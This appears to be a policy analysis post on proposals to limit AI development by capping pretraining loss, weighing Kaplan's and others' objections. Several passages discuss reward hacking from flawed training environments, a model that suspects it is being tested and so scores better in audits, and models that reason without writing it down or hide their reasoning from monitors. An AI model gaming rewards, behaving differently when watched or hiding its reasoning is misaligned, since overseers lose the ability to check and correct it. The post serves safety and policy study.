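Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on error per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead fixes this, giving 0.20 for both models. Companies would also have to test on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

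Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent organization could quite easily build a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The organization would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, since a model that has seen a text in training will predict it too well.

### Abilities that nobody can place on the scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because evaluators can't work back from an acceptable risk to a loss of 0.70 if they don't know what a model at 0.70 can do. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent progress, but the next important ability might appear at 0.72 or 0.65.

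Pachocki acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that nobody knows how low loss can go. It can never reach zero because some text is impossible to predict perfectly. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same drop removes only 13%.

Neither problem troubles Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because they think AI companies should slow down now. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations all inadequate. Anyone who agrees can accept a limit at today's best loss without knowing what models with a lower loss could do. Someone who would slow down only for a specific danger needs to know much more about what a given loss indicates about a model's abilities.

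### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

#### Progress after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

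| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 but index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

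Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each one with an adjustment for tokenization, and fitted this equation:

index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The value *c* is how quickly scores rise when loss stays the same. It was 6.9 points a year, or 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text, which makes OpenAI's reliance on code less worrying.

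If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. His models come from a period when developers could improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make progress faster than he estimates. But they might also run out of gains from the same base model. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

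#### A number that is cheap to manipulate

Companies normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version might be enough. Suppose 0.2% of the tokens in the test text are of some unusual kind, and a company trains its model to give each one a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.04 to the loss, which equals three months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

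Kaplan is more concerned about changes that don't look like cheating. Developers usually make smaller training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. He argues that it could lower its score on an index only by selling a worse product or lying.

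He is right about the difference in cost, but overstates how hard it is to get a low index score. A company can also get one by testing its model with poor prompts and tools, without making the product worse. Either measure would therefore need outside testers.

Davidmanheim thinks that loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

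#### A push towards riskier training

The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to build on smaller base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with tasks and rewards. A badly designed reward can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links flawed environments to some recent alignment incidents.

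He also reports how often four recent Claude models misbehaved in automated audits, on a scale where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. All four went through the same later training, so stronger base models seem to learn good behavior more easily.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly accepts. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The comparison varies the base model and keeps the later training the same, whereas a limit would change the later training and leave the base model the same. Training one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning would be a more direct test. His point about flawed environments is stronger because it concerns something that has already gone wrong.

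OpenAI has the opposite worry because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this and notes that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. They may, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

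### Progress that companies save up

A limit on finished models doesn't stop research into better ways to train them. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate unused algorithms, and that anyone who stole them could use them immediately. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could quickly rise to roughly where they would have been without it.

Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a reply to Davidmanheim. He would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research, or make them wait before using new models. Larsen and colleagues respond that nearly every way of slowing down lets something accumulate, whether algorithms, compute or finished models. Delay is harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. They support Pachocki's proposal if a reasonable independent body enforces it,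 but would prefer a proposal that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms.

A company can also slow down without a shared measure. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights. Outsiders can check a delay more easily than a loss figure, but researchers can still improve their algorithms during the delay.

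### What Kaplan would track instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), these are the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 机器之心 also includes how involved people remain in that research.

A limit on overall ability might restrict Anthropic first, according to its own figures. Its best internal model scored 186.3 on AECI in November, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.) Kaplan's preference for the index therefore doesn't look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

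He combines these measurements with two safeguards. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would also wait some days before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could test it first.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of the work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

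The general measures become available at different times, and each has a different blind spot:

| Measure | When the developer knows it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning and tools |
| Capability index | After reinforcement learning | Skills that no benchmark covers |

A developer could therefore use compute to decide when to notify a regulator, loss to decide whether to begin reinforcement learning, and the index together with monitoring tests to decide whether staff may use the finished model. An index limit alone would come too late for the first two decisions because the developer would already have trained the model.

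### When a measure without a link to harm is enough

General measures are easiest to use for screening and reporting, because a mistaken extra test or report does little harm. A developer can justify skipping the tests if the model is far less capable overall than older models with a good record and has had no special training. But a developer can't use a general measure to decide whether to turn on a biology filter, because a model with a loss well above 0.70 may already give dangerous help.

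Pausing development is much more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily require a list of dangers. As with Heron's filter, a company can compare expected costs, using only the total probability of serious harm, how much harm a pause would prevent and the cost of pausing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model will have some dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. The harm would amount to 100 units, and pausing costs 1 unit whether or not the danger is real.

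If the company used the pause to build better monitors, and this would prevent a third of the harm, pausing would be right at any probability above 3%, so the company should pause at 5%. If competitors carried on and the company learned nothing, the pause might prevent only 1% of the harm, which is 1 unit. Pausing would then not be worthwhile, however likely the danger was.

The case for a limit therefore depends more on what companies do with the time and whether their competitors join than on whether 0.70 is exactly the right number. If OpenAI is right that lower loss makes models harder to monitor, the case also rests on more than a guess about unknown dangers. Weaker monitoring makes many kinds of harm harder to catch, so a company could justify a limit without knowing which harm to expect.

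Pachocki's milestone is therefore the part that needs the most work. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Companies could at least agree beforehand on a test of the new monitors and on who outside the companies will run it. The test, for example, could measure the share of planted sabotage the monitors catch when a model hides its reasoning.
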